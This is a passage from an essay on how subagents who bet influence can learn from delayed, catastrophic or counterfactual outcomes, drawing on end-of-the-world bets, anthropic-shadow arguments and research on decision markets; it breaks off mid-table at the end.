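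Suppose a town is deciding whether to raise its sea wall, which is worth the cost if the sea has more than a 0.4 chance of reaching the top of the present wall within a century. Subagent A gives this a probability of 0.83 and B gives it 0.15. If they have equal influence, the group's probability is 0.49 and the town raises the wall. If B had started with three quarters of the influence, the group's probability would have been 0.32 and the town would have left the wall alone. The town will eventually learn which subagent forecast better, but only after it has acted on the group's probability.

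Once the sea has reached that height, A and B also stop disagreeing about whether it would. A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.85, which can improve decisions about other things, such as the sea level in the following century, if A's skill carries over to them. But the bet can never improve the decision about the first wall.

### Evidence on the way

Bets on nearer observations can shift influence much sooner. Suppose the sea will reach the top of the wall if at least five of the next ten decades bring a fast rise, and that A gives each decade a 0.6 chance of a fast rise while B gives it 0.3. These chances produce their probabilities of 0.83 and 0.15 that the sea will reach the top. A's influence relative to B's doubles after each fast decade and falls by a little under half after each slow one.

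If the first two decades are fast, A's share rises to 0.80. A's probability that the sea will reach the top rises to 0.95 and B's to 0.45. Both are above 0.4, so A and B agree to raise the wall, 80 years before the original question settles. If the first two decades are slow, A's share falls to 0.25 and the group's probability to 0.19. A town that can safely wait twenty years therefore has good reason to wait.

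Suppose instead that A and B expect exactly the same water levels for ninety years, after which A thinks an ice sheet will give way and B thinks it will hold. Every likelihood ratio is 1 for those ninety years, so each subagent keeps half of the influence, as if the two were observationally equivalent. Waiting during that time doesn't show the town which subagent is right, so whether it raises the wall depends on the starting shares.

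Many disagreements will produce only a little evidence before they are settled. Suppose A thinks the chance of a storm flooding the town in any given year is 1.2 percent, and B thinks it is 1.0 percent. They can bet on this every year, starting with equal shares of influence. If A is right, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's grows by about 0.0002 a year on average. At that rate, A's influence would take roughly 12,000 years to reach ten times B's.

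### Slow feedback among human forecasters

Delay harms human forecasters in another way. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) concludes that forecasting tournaments, which score people's probabilities against what later happens, are poorly suited to assessing risks to humanity's survival because of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, by which time it may be too late to act. Questions that resolve quickly have a debatable bearing on the risk.

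Karger and colleagues point out that people need prompt results to learn, and that people who must wait ten or twenty years for a score feel less accountable for being accurate. They cite earlier work by Tetlock in which delayed feedback led forecasters, especially those who reason from one big theory, to make stronger claims based on theory. The subagents in the model do not grow careless while they wait, so the model understates the problem for people.

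Discussion does not reliably settle a disagreement while the result of the bet is still unknown. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), generalists with strong forecasting records spent four months discussing short- and long-run threats to humanity with specialists, and both groups had incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

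Despite its diagnosis, the 2022 report argues that forecasters who can see only one to five years ahead would still be very valuable, because governments can adjust policy in small steps as risks develop. This works when the sea rises gradually over decades, but not when an ice sheet collapses without warning or a sea wall takes longer to build than the warning allows. The report proposes using early indicators and scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts. Both remedies replace the distant outcome with something that can be measured sooner. The report projects that accuracy will stay above chance as far out as 2040, but acknowledges that nobody knows how quickly the link between early signs and later outcomes will weaken.

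### Merely delayed, or never settled

Subagents who disagree about a steady trend, or about something that happens often, will usually settle most of their disagreement long before the date in the question, because they also make different predictions about next year. I expect this to be partly true of many hundred-year questions about climate, population or economic growth.

Subagents that disagree about a late and sudden change will keep disagreeing until the change is due, and the agent may not last that long. The town can expect to exist in a hundred years, so it will eventually learn about the ice sheet, though too late to help it decide about the wall. A woman of forty whose subagents disagree about the same ice sheet will probably die decades before the first observation that could shift their influence. If she is deciding whether to leave money for the wall in her will, her subagents'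 disagreement is as permanent as one about what a crab feels, so their starting shares of influence will determine what she does.

Disagreements about the exact rate of rare events can also outlast the town. They often don't change the right decision, since a town that should prepare for a 1.2 percent yearly risk of flooding should usually prepare for a 1.0 percent risk too. They matter when the cost of preparing falls between the expected losses at the two rates, or when the subagents' rates are both tiny but differ by a large factor. If A gives a disaster one chance in a thousand each year and B gives it one in a million, a century without it lowers A's share only from 0.50 to about 0.475. A longer-lived agent would learn more, unless the disaster would destroy it.

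## Can a bet about a catastrophe be paid?

Suppose a pessimist thinks the world will end by 2030, and an optimist offers to bet her $100 that it won't. She would have to pay him if the world survived, but nobody would be left to pay her if it ended, so she should refuse the bet however sure she is.

The usual solution is for the optimist to pay the pessimist now, and for the pessimist to pay back a larger sum later if the world still exists. In an Econlib (2012) post, the economist Garett Jones called this an "uninsurance policy", because the seller (the pessimist) pays out only if things turn out fine. He thought a seller with collateral might promise $2 in twelve years for each dollar received now, and a seller without it perhaps $4.

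In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI outside human control will destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if such an AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. For the purposes of the bet, the world has not ended if biological humans still live on the Earth's surface on that date. If either man dies before then, his heirs take his place.

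### What probability makes the bet worthwhile

Let $p$ be the probability that the world ends before the repayment date, and let $r$ be the yearly real interest rate, meaning interest after inflation. Suppose the pessimist values a dollar in a surviving 2030 at $1/(1+r)^{13}$ dollars today. She then gains on average if $100 is more than the present value of what she expects to repay:

$$100 > \frac{200\,(1-p)}{(1+r)^{13}},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > 1-\frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}.$$

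An optimist who calculates the same way gains if his own probability is below that break-even figure, so the bet attracts both of them when their probabilities lie on either side of it. Without interest, the break-even probability is 50 percent. At 3 percent real interest it is about 27 percent, since $1.03^{13}$ is 1.47.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability over 13 years | Break-even probability over 4 years |
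|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% | 48% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

The answer depends heavily on the interest rate over thirteen years. Caplan called the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", because above that rate he could double his money without betting.

Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan, since the end of the world would cancel a mortgage too. This makes it hard to infer a probability from the bet. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 3 percent real interest, he would have owed $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and nothing if the world had ended first. A pessimist who could get that loan should prefer it to the bet, whether she gives the end of the world a probability of 30 percent or 90 percent. Her probability affects the choice only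 when she can't borrow more on better terms.

Yudkowsky said that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He commented that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of survival.

### The bets with Greg Colbourn

Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has since accepted larger bets on shorter terms. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the first. Colbourn thought that AI with general human abilities was at most five years away and would then have about a 90 percent chance of bringing doom. Vasco Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn promised €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027.

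Grilo estimated that shares would earn him 5 percent a year after inflation, or 20 percent by the repayment date. For the bet to match that return, he needed to receive at least 60 percent of the promised sum on average, and he expected about 90 percent. He thought the risk of extinction was tiny, so nearly all of the missing 10 percent came from his doubt that he would be paid even if the world survived.

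In March 2025 Colbourn made a similar arrangement. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed*, bruce (2025) set it out as a promise of a gift, hoping this would make it easier to enforce. The donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, in 2025 dollars, each on condition that more than a billion people were alive at the time. Ignoring interest, and assuming the world is equally likely to last until each date, Colbourn breaks even on average if the chance of a catastrophe is one in three.

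*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes the most recent bet, in which Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and Colbourn agreed to pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. Caplan will double his money in less than four years, a real return of at least 19 percent a year. Few borrowers with good credit would pay that much, so Colbourn's acceptance is better evidence that he expects a catastrophe than Yudkowsky's was. It is still weak evidence, because Colbourn has said that a major reason for such bets is to show publicly how seriously he takes the danger.

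### Keeping the repayment safe

Several people who commented on Grilo's post thought that Colbourn could not gain by the bet unless he meant to spend everything before the repayment date. Suppose a pessimist owns $200 and receives another $100. If she must keep $200 for the repayment, she can spend only $100 before the date, instead of the $200 she could have spent without the bet. She will have spent $100 less if the world ends, and if it survives, she must pay the optimist $200.

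She gains only if she also spends the money she would need for the repayment. But then, if the world survives, she has to find $200 elsewhere, and the optimist has good reason to worry that she won't. The more firmly she believes the world will end, the less reason she has to save for a repayment. A reader of Jones's post made part of this point in 2012, noting that someone who can sell such policies only up to her net worth could raise the same money by selling what she owns.

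One answer is for the pessimist to pledge something she can keep using, such as her house. If she borrows against it, she has the cash and still lives there. *Loans are bets on doom* suggests a mortgage that defers as much of the interest and principal as possible. The prepaid bet closely resembles a loan, because receiving $100 now and repaying $200 in ten years is borrowing at 7.18 percent a year. Colbourn was willing to pledge a house, but he had heard that such a contract would probably be unenforceable. He also considered escrow, which ties up the funds, and cryptocurrency contracts, which require collateral worth much more than the debt.

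A pessimist could also repay from later earnings. With a steady salary, she could spend all her savings before 2030 if the contract gave her another year to pay. This works in theory if the optimist trusts her to keep earning and to pay.

Colbourn defended the bet by arguing that a given sum would do more than twice as much good at PauseAI in 2024 as in 2028, because it might lower the risk. Critics replied that he could donate his own money or borrow more cheaply. He answered that banks would not lend to him without a stable income, and that loans secured on cryptocurrency cost about 10 percent, a rate that could rise. If he could neither borrow cheaply nor easily sell his assets, the bet may have made sense for him. It would make less sense for an ordinary pessimist who can borrow cheaply through a mortgage.

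Caplan says he has never met anyone who expected AI to destroy the world and claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the time left. But *You can't really bet on doom* lists reasons why sincere pessimists may behave normally. A pessimist may be wrong only about the date, and lose the bet two years before the catastrophe. Odd financial choices also make the people she wants to persuade trust her less. People who learn that they will die soon change their non-medical spending surprisingly little, so not spending more is poor evidence that a pessimist is insincere. One reader added that somebody who gives the world only a 5 percent chance of surviving should still plan for survival, since savings will matter only in that case. The essay recommends betting on events that would come before a catastrophe.

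Prepayment gives the two sides a reason to bet, but no one can learn from a catastrophe afterward, because Caplan has won in every world where people can look up the result. Even if the true risk before 2030 were 60 percent, anyone alive to check his record on these bets would find that he had won them all.

### When the stake is influence

Subagents who bet influence run into the same difficulty. Suppose A expects a 5 percent risk each year of a catastrophe that would destroy the whole agent, B expects 0.1 percent, and they start with equal influence. A gives thirty years of survival a probability of $0.95^{30}$, or 0.215, and B gives it $0.999^{30}$, or 0.970. If the agent survives, A's share becomes

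$$\frac{0.5\times 0.215}{0.5\times 0.215+0.5\times 0.970}=0.18.$$

A gave a probability of 0.785 that the catastrophe would happen within the thirty years, and B gave 0.030. If it does happen, the rule gives A about 96 percent of the influence, but by then there are no decisions left to make.

| Years | Group's initial probability of surviving that long | A's share if it survives | A's share if it does not | Group's estimate of yearly risk if it survives |
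|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | – | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 38% | 98% | 1.9% |
| 30 | 0.59 | 18% | 96% | 1.0% |
| 60 | 0.49 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.7% | 91% | 0.1% |

The rule is fair in advance, because by the group's own probabilities A's expected share after thirty years is 0.593 × 0.181 + 0.407 × 0.964 = 0.50, which is what A started with. But in every row, the group has moved toward B if it can still act, and A gains share only when the group can no longer act.

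It helps to count only the influence a subagent can use. Without a bet, A would keep half of the influence in a world to which it assigns a probability of 0.215, so its expected usable share is 0.107. The bet lowers that share to 0.215 × 0.181, or 0.039, and raises B's from 0.485 to 0.795. In the first section both subagents expected to gain from a bet, but here only B does. If A cares about having a say in decisions, it should refuse for the same reason that the pessimist refuses the plain bet for $100.

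B could settle its side of the bet in advance with influence. Suppose B gives A an extra 0.15 of the influence this year, and A gives B 0.3 of the influence in year thirty if the agent gets that far. A receives 0.15 and values what it gives up at 0.3 × 0.215, or 0.064. B gives up 0.15 and values what it receives at 0.3 × 0.970, or 0.291. Both gain if a unit of influence is equally useful in the two years. A doesn't have to set aside influence to return to B, because it could never have used year thirty's influence any sooner.

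This trade makes sense if A and B have different goals and are dividing up control. Critch and Russell's theorem leaves the starting weights to bargaining, so A could bargain for a larger one in return for accepting the later losses. The trade makes less sense if A and B share their goals and differ only in their beliefs, because their shares then work as probabilities of being right, and giving A extra influence would raise the group's estimate of the risk without any new evidence. Such subagents need to know whether thirty years of survival is good evidence that B is right, rather than how to compensate A.

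### Is survival evidence of safety?

If 500 agents face a yearly risk of 5 percent and another 500 face a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, about 107 of the first 500 and 485 of the second will remain after thirty years. A survivor who doesn't know which risk it faces should give the higher one a probability of 107 in 592, or 18 percent, which is also A's share. The survivors' average risk in the next year is 1.0 percent, which matches the group's estimate. If survival had left A with half of the influence, the survivors would greatly overestimate their danger.

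Smaller cases support the same reasoning. Suppose a diver picks one of two unlabelled air tanks, one of which kills nine users in ten while the other kills one in a hundred. If she surfaces, she should think it about 91 percent likely that she took the safer tank, and she should use it again, even though she could never have observed her own death.

The opposing argument starts from that limitation. However dangerous the world is, observers will never find a past catastrophe that would have prevented their existence. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) points out that, for this reason, people can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow but cannot expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday.

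*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates how survivors can underestimate the risk of a catastrophe. Its example is a huge volcanic eruption that has an even chance of happening in a million years and that humans would survive one time in ten. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption and still contain people. The other 50 have an eruption, and people survive in only 5 of them. People therefore find an eruption in their past in 5 of 55 worlds, or 9 percent, although the true chance was 50 percent. The paper uses the ratio between these figures, 5.5, as a measure of overconfidence. The ratio grows without limit as the eruption becomes more certain to kill everyone, and the paper concludes that the historical record deserves no confidence as a guide to events that would certainly cause human extinction.

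The 9 percent is the right answer to the question of whether an eruption lies in one's own past. It misleads only someone who takes it for the chance of an eruption in the next million years. Whether people who know how the record came about would still underestimate the risk depends on how they treat their own existence, and the paper's more general model makes this easy to see. In that model, each of $N$ periods brings a disaster with probability $\alpha$, each disaster kills everyone with probability $\beta$, and $k$ disasters appear in the record. The probability that observers exist and find that record is

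$$\binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}\,(1-\beta)^k.$$

The terms involving $\alpha$ in this formula are the same as they would be if we ignored selection effects. So if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are independent in the prior, as Ćirković and colleagues assume, the record supports the same estimate of the disaster rate as the simple method.

The result changes if one takes the existence of observers as given. The formula must then be divided by the probability that observers exist, $(1-\alpha\beta)^N$. If every disaster is lethal, $\beta$ is 1 and observers always see an empty record. The formula and the divisor both reduce to $(1-\alpha)^N$, so their ratio is 1 for every value of $\alpha$. A and B then both gave the observed result a probability of 1, and thirty years of survival shifts no influence between them.

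The disagreement is therefore about whether to divide. Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) argues that unobservable histories do not bias estimates of catastrophic risk the way survivorship bias does. An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concludes that the simple estimate from the past record is probably sound, though its author admits a high chance of having missed something, since many capable people disagree.

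Some people who accept the selection effect have looked for evidence that it doesn't bias. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom reason that if catastrophes often destroyed planets, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early. They use Earth's formation about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang to derive an upper limit on the rate of such catastrophes. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that Earth's formation date gives no information about the rate.

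The case for counting survival as evidence is stronger for an agent and its subagents than for the Earth's distant past. A and B stated their probabilities at the start of the thirty years, and the agent existed then whichever of them was right. They could predict its survival, and that prediction could have failed, as with the diver. When people reason from the existence of their species, nobody was there beforehand to hold a prior, and it is much less clear what they should have expected to observe.

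Even so, survival is evidence only against risks that would already have shown themselves. A reader's comment on the essay *A Pin and a Balloon* contrasts a tank that survived a dozen battles by luck, and is as sound as any other tank, with a plane that is full of holes and can fly but cannot land. A subagent who agrees with B about these thirty years but expects the danger to grow afterwards loses no influence to B during them, like the town's subagent who expected the ice sheet to give way after ninety years.

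### An error that only catastrophe would correct

If A starts with too much influence, quiet years will correct the mistake, but if B does, only the catastrophe would correct it, and that destroys the group. Suppose the true risk is 5 percent a year but A starts with only 1 percent of the influence. The group then estimates the yearly risk at 0.15 percent, about a thirtieth of the true figure. If the group survives thirty years, A's share falls to 0.2 percent and the estimate falls further. The calculation with 1,000 agents doesn't help here, because it assumed that the starting shares matched the true proportions.

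Smaller disasters can move influence the other way. Suppose A and B agree that for each catastrophe there are four lesser disasters of the same kind, which the agent survives. A then expects a lesser disaster in 20 percent of years and B in 0.4 percent, so each one multiplies A's influence relative to B's by fifty. A quiet year, with no disaster of either size, multiplies it by about 0.75. One lesser disaster therefore offsets nearly fourteen quiet years, and an agent that keeps suffering them will come to act on A's estimate before a catastrophe happens. Ćirković and colleagues describe another source of evidence, which is counting the asteroids that pass near the Earth to estimate the risk of an impact. That count does not depend on which impacts the Earth happened to escape.

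Either kind of evidence helps only if A and B roughly agree on how it bears on the catastrophe. They probably can for asteroid impacts, since the same physics governs small and large asteroids. They may not agree about a danger that has no smaller version. If A thinks such a catastrophe would come without warning, then A's and B's predictions for any year differ only on whether the agent will survive that year. Each year the agent survives, the group takes the risk a little less seriously.

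## Can a bet settle what would have followed from an action not taken?

The subagents of any group may disagree sharply about an action that the group rejects, and the group never sees what the action would have done. For example, a council that keeps a mill open never learns how closing it would have affected the river.

Subagents can still bet on what would follow from an action by making a *called-off bet*, in which the two sides name a condition and take their stakes back if it is not met. One subagent might bet that the river will be clean next year if the council closes the mill. If the council leaves the mill open, both sides take their stakes back and neither's influence changes.

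In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using bets of this kind to make decisions. In a *decision market*, traders bet on the outcome of each available action, and the decision-maker takes the action with the best price. The exchange then calls off the bets on the other actions.

### How an error goes unnoticed

Suppose a group repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, and its usual action succeeds 55 percent of the time. Subagent A thinks an alternative would succeed 60 percent of the time, and B thinks 40 percent. If they have equal influence, the group gives the alternative a 50 percent chance, so it keeps choosing the usual action. A and B agree about the usual action, so its results never shift influence between them, and they still have equal influence after 10,000 decisions. If A is right, the group has missed about 500 successes by then.

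In game theory, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes players who each do what is best given their beliefs, which are right about everything they observe but may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. Suppose a shopkeeper wrongly believes that her rival would answer a price cut with a price war. She never cuts her prices, so she never sees anything to contradict her. The more familiar Nash equilibrium rules this out by assuming that she knows how her rival would respond. In a companion paper of the same year, Fudenberg and Levine showed that very patient players who live long enough will experiment enough to correct such mistakes. Impatient players don't, because the losses from a trial come now and the gains come later.

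The group differs from the shopkeeper in that one of its members, A, already holds the correct belief. But A lacks the influence to get the alternative tried, and cannot gain influence on this question until the group tries it.

### Paying for honest forecasts

A decision-maker who buys forecasts from outside experts has a further problem, because the experts can influence which of their forecasts get tested. Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, proved that if the decision-maker always picks the action with the best forecast, no way of scoring forecasts makes honesty the best policy for every expert.

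Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, illustrate this with a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives the first developer a 60 percent chance and the second 80 percent. An expert believes the right figures are 70 and 80. If she corrects the first figure, the manager still hires the second developer, the exchange calls off the bets on the first, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes the second developer's figure down to 69, the manager hires the first, and she profits from her correction. Nobody finds out that she lied about the second developer, because that developer never does the project.

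In Chen and colleagues' repair, the manager must choose at random, giving every developer some chance of the job, and must divide each payment by the chance the hired developer had. If the first developer has a 5 percent chance, payments on forecasts about him are 20 times larger. The expert is paid a twentieth as often but 20 times as much, so on average she earns what she would have earned if the manager had been certain to hire him.

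To see the effect on the liar, suppose that when an expert changes a forecast, the manager pays her $100 times the change in the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gives to the actual outcome. If the change is negative, she pays the manager.

| | Always hire the best forecast | Random choice, scaled payments |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the first figure to 70 | $0 | $2.16 on average |
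| Also lowers the second figure to 69 | $2.16 on average | –$0.91 on average |

The lie about the second developer now costs her about $3.07 on average, no matter how likely the manager is to hire him. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to get the same average payments from ordinary trading. When there is a 5 percent chance that the manager will take an action, a contract on it pays $20 if the manager takes the action and it succeeds, and nothing otherwise. Traders don't need to know the chance in advance, as long as they trust the manager to keep it above zero.

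No payment rule can reward honest forecasts about an action unless there is some chance that the action will be taken. Chen and colleagues prove this by comparing two experts who disagree only about an action that the decision-maker is certain not to take. Both expect the same payment for any given report, so no rule can make each of them expect more for reporting her own opinion than for reporting the other's.

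The repair increases the possible losses for both the expert and the manager, though. If the expert honestly improves the first developer's figure and he gets the job, she wins $308 if he finishes on time and loses $575 if he doesn't. The calculation assumes that she cares only about the average, but few people would accept such stakes for an expected $2.16. To find the smallest chance a manager can give an action without risking more than the budget, Chen and colleagues divide the largest payment that might fall due, before scaling, by that budget. If the payment is $50 and the budget is $1,000, every action needs a chance of at least 5 percent. With ten actions, the best-looking one could then get at most 55 percent.

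They also doubt that anyone would believe a manager who promised to hire at random, since managers prefer the faster developer. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still calls using market-like mechanisms for real decisions generally a hard problem, citing Othman and Sandholm.

A subagent that cares about its influence may likewise steer the group toward actions on which it expects to win its bets. But a group should hesitate to copy the scaled payments. If shares of influence are treated as probabilities of being right, one success of the rejected action should multiply A's influence relative to B's by 1.5. Scaling the logarithmic payment by 20 would instead multiply it by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, as if the group had seen 20 successes. Influence should shift by the ordinary, unscaled rule, so the group has to wait for trials to accumulate.

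### What the trials cost

When the group tries the alternative, each success raises A's influence relative to B's by half, and each failure lowers it by a third. If A's figure of 0.6 is right, the natural logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}=0.081$$

per trial. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of 3.0, so reaching them takes about 37 trials. If the group tries the alternative once in 20 decisions, that is about 740 decisions. Chance can delay this further. After 37 trials, B will still be ahead about one time in ten.

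The number of trials rises steeply as the disagreement narrows.

| A's rate (correct) and B's rate | Trials to reach 20 to 1 | Decisions, trying 1 in 20 | Decisions, trying 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 9 | 180 | 880 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 37 | 740 | 3,700 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 149 | 3,000 | 14,900 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 3,744 | 75,000 | 374,000 |

These figures overstate the delay in one respect, because the group doesn't need odds of 20 to 1 before it acts. The alternative looks better than the usual action once A holds more than three quarters of the influence, which happens when successes outnumber failures by three. The group then switches and sees a result at every decision, unless a run of failures makes it switch back.

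The group also doesn't have to spread the trials out. It expects to lose 0.05 of a success on each trial, so it would never run one if it considered only the next decision. Running 37 in a row would lose it a little under two successes. If A is right, which the group gives an even chance, it gains 0.05 of a success at every later decision, so on average the trials make up for the loss if about 75 decisions follow them. A group with more than about 110 decisions left, including the 37 trials, should therefore run them right away, one after another, even if it ignores the chance of stopping early. This assumes that the trials identify the right subagent, which they sometimes won't.

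*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) includes a willingness to experiment in its definition of rationality. The agent faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. Roughly, the agent must test each feasibly computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations earn the predicted rewards. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects, the agent can ignore it only after tests have shown that the rewards fall short of its predictions.

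A promises 0.6 from the alternative, and the usual action gives 0.55, so this agent has to try the alternative. If the alternative succeeds only 40 percent of the time, A falls short by 0.2 per trial on average, which soon shows in its record. B's pessimism needs no separate test, because if nobody promised more than 0.55, the group would choose the usual action whether the true figure was 0.5 or 0.4. Testing only optimistic claims therefore covers the disagreements that could change the decision. The tests can also become rarer over time, so that the average loss per decision from testing shrinks toward zero. However, the guarantee is about the very long run and gives no date by which a particular subagent's mistaken pessimism will be overruled.

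Simulations suggest that a group can learn well in this way even when each agent has only part of the relevant information. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), the group repeatedly chose among options and saw only the result of the one it picked. With scores scaled as Chen and colleagues propose, it learned as efficiently as a single agent that had all the information.

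### Do conditional markets estimate the effect of an action?

A group may learn little about an action's effects, even if it takes the action often, when it chooses when to take it. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to half of her patients, and 60 percent of them recover, compared with 40 percent of the rest. A thinks the drug raises anyone's chance of recovery from 40 to 60 percent. B thinks the drug does nothing and the doctor picks the stronger patients. Both predict the same records, so betting on the records shifts no influence between them. If she chose the patients by lottery, A would still expect 60 percent of the treated patients to recover, while B would expect 50 percent.

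Bets that are called off unless someone takes an action also have this problem, because they concern what happens *if* the action occurs, which may differ from what happens *because* of it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) raised this objection to *futarchy*, Hanson's name for government by decision markets. Hanson's early slides, *Conditional Markets*, already list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. The dispute became heated in 2025, when the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional markets cannot guide decisions.

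Dynomight gives the example of two markets on Tesla's share price, one that counts only if the board fires Elon Musk and one that counts only if it keeps him. A trader might think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but also have heard a rumour that the board's chair wants to ruin Musk. If the chair did fire him, the rumour would look true, and she might go on to damage the company. The trader would then bet on a lower price if Musk is fired, despite thinking that firing him would raise it.

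Hanson's essay *Decision Selection Bias* accepts that such distortions can reverse the market's advice. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, a company will be worth 150 if it keeps its chief executive and 140 if it dismisses him. In the other, the figures are 60 and 90. Dismissing him is better on average, at 115 against 105. But if the board knows which case it is in and the traders don't, it will keep him in the first case and dismiss him in the second. The traders will therefore price the company at 150 if he stays and 90 if he goes, which favors keeping him. The essay gives a similar example, calls it a worst case, and argues that the problem is rare across the range of possible cases.

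Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that letting the market make the decision doesn't avoid this problem. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay a dollar for heads. When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. If traders expect to learn which kind of coin B is before the close, its contract is worth buying at any price below a dollar, because they will either win or get their money back. Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, ran this market, with the type of coin B to be revealed a day before the close. The price of coin B rose to about 90 percent.

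Dynomight also offers a theorem about exchanges that refund every bet when the final price is below some threshold. Two traders may agree about everything that will happen if the price ends above the threshold but disagree about what the action would do if it doesn't. They expect the same return from any bid, so no payout rule can make both of them bid what they believe. The theorem is very close to Chen and colleagues' proof, but it doesn't apply to their repair because their decision-maker never rules an action out.

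In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that the prices in the coin example are badly biased. He blamed the order of events, in which traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then somebody decides. By the time Bailey's market closed, everyone knew what coin B was and the prices were right. Hanson recommends deciding at an announced time, right after the prices form, and letting people who know the decision-maker's thinking trade beforehand.

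Dynomight had proposed a harder version. Each day there is a one in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a one in 30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B. The two events are equally likely to come first, which makes the contract on coin B worth about 74 cents, so the worse coin would be ahead if the market closed suddenly. Hanson conceded this too, and proposed a separate market just before each possible moment of decision, with "wait" as a third option.

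*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* objects that the coins are artificial, since real decisions rarely come with exact odds or a scheduled revelation. It compares the coin problem to gerrymandering, a real defect of elections but hardly a reason to give up on them. A reader of Dynomight's essay argued that traders will pay too much for an option that looks unlikely to be chosen, because they expect a refund. But someone whose purchase would tip the decision gets no refund, and so has to care what the action will do. If this is right, the inflated prices mostly belong to options that lose anyway. The argument fails for the coins, because buyers of coin B know that bad news will arrive in time to cancel their bet.

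Both sides accept that deciding at random removes the bias. Hanson's essay suggests that an organisation should randomly reject 5 percent of the changes it would otherwise adopt, which sacrifices less than randomly adopting changes it dislikes. Random rejection gives a sound estimate of what happens without a change, but the estimate of what happens with one may still be inaccurate. A reader added that the bets would have to be conditional on random rejection, not just on rejection.

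A cleaner version uses a lottery to pick a small share of cases, and in those cases a lottery also chooses the action. In all the other cases the bets are cancelled and the decision-maker is free to act on the prices. Critics reply that if only one market in a hundred settles, a contractor who wants the job can push up its own market price at little risk, while an honest trader ties up money for a bet that will probably be cancelled. Supporters answer that a trader can safely stake the same money on all hundred markets, because only one will settle. Nobody has tested this at scale. One enthusiast opened markets on the results of randomised experiments on himself, ran two of the experiments and scored the markets. He called his result *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy*, and described the calculation behind that title as "very bad statistical practice".

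Dynomight is right that a called-off bet does not by itself measure an effect, and Hanson is probably right that careful timing removes much of the error when a market makes the decision. Timing helps a single decision-maker's subagents less, because they have to learn from whatever the group happened to do. Choosing actions by lottery is the safer way for them to find out what an action does.

### Choices that the group makes only once

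Suppose a group can dam a valley or leave it alone. Subagent A gives the dam a 0.6 chance of doing more good than harm, and subagent B gives it 0.4. If the group builds the dam and it does well, A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. That single result is weak evidence, and it comes too late to guide the choice. If the group leaves the valley alone, it learns nothing about what the dam would have done. Choosing by lottery would not help, because there are no later valleys where the group could use the answer. It could also do serious damage, because a lottery that gives every option some chance would sometimes pick a disastrous one.

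The group can look for evidence from something similar that it can repeat, for example by studying dams in other valleys or closing a mill for a month before closing it for good. Such evidence shifts influence to the extent that A and B predicted it differently, but it improves the decision only if each subagent's view of the other dams is tied to its view of this one. If B thinks that other dams do well but that this valley's rock is unusually weak, good results elsewhere won't reduce B's influence.

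### What would have happened this time

Suppose a trial randomly assigns a thousand patients to receive a treatment and another thousand to go without it. Half of each group recovers and half dies. A concludes that the treatment changes nothing. B thinks that it saves half of the patients and kills the other half.

| Patient's fate without treatment | Fate with treatment | Share of patients, according to A | Share of patients, according to B |
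|---|---|---|---|
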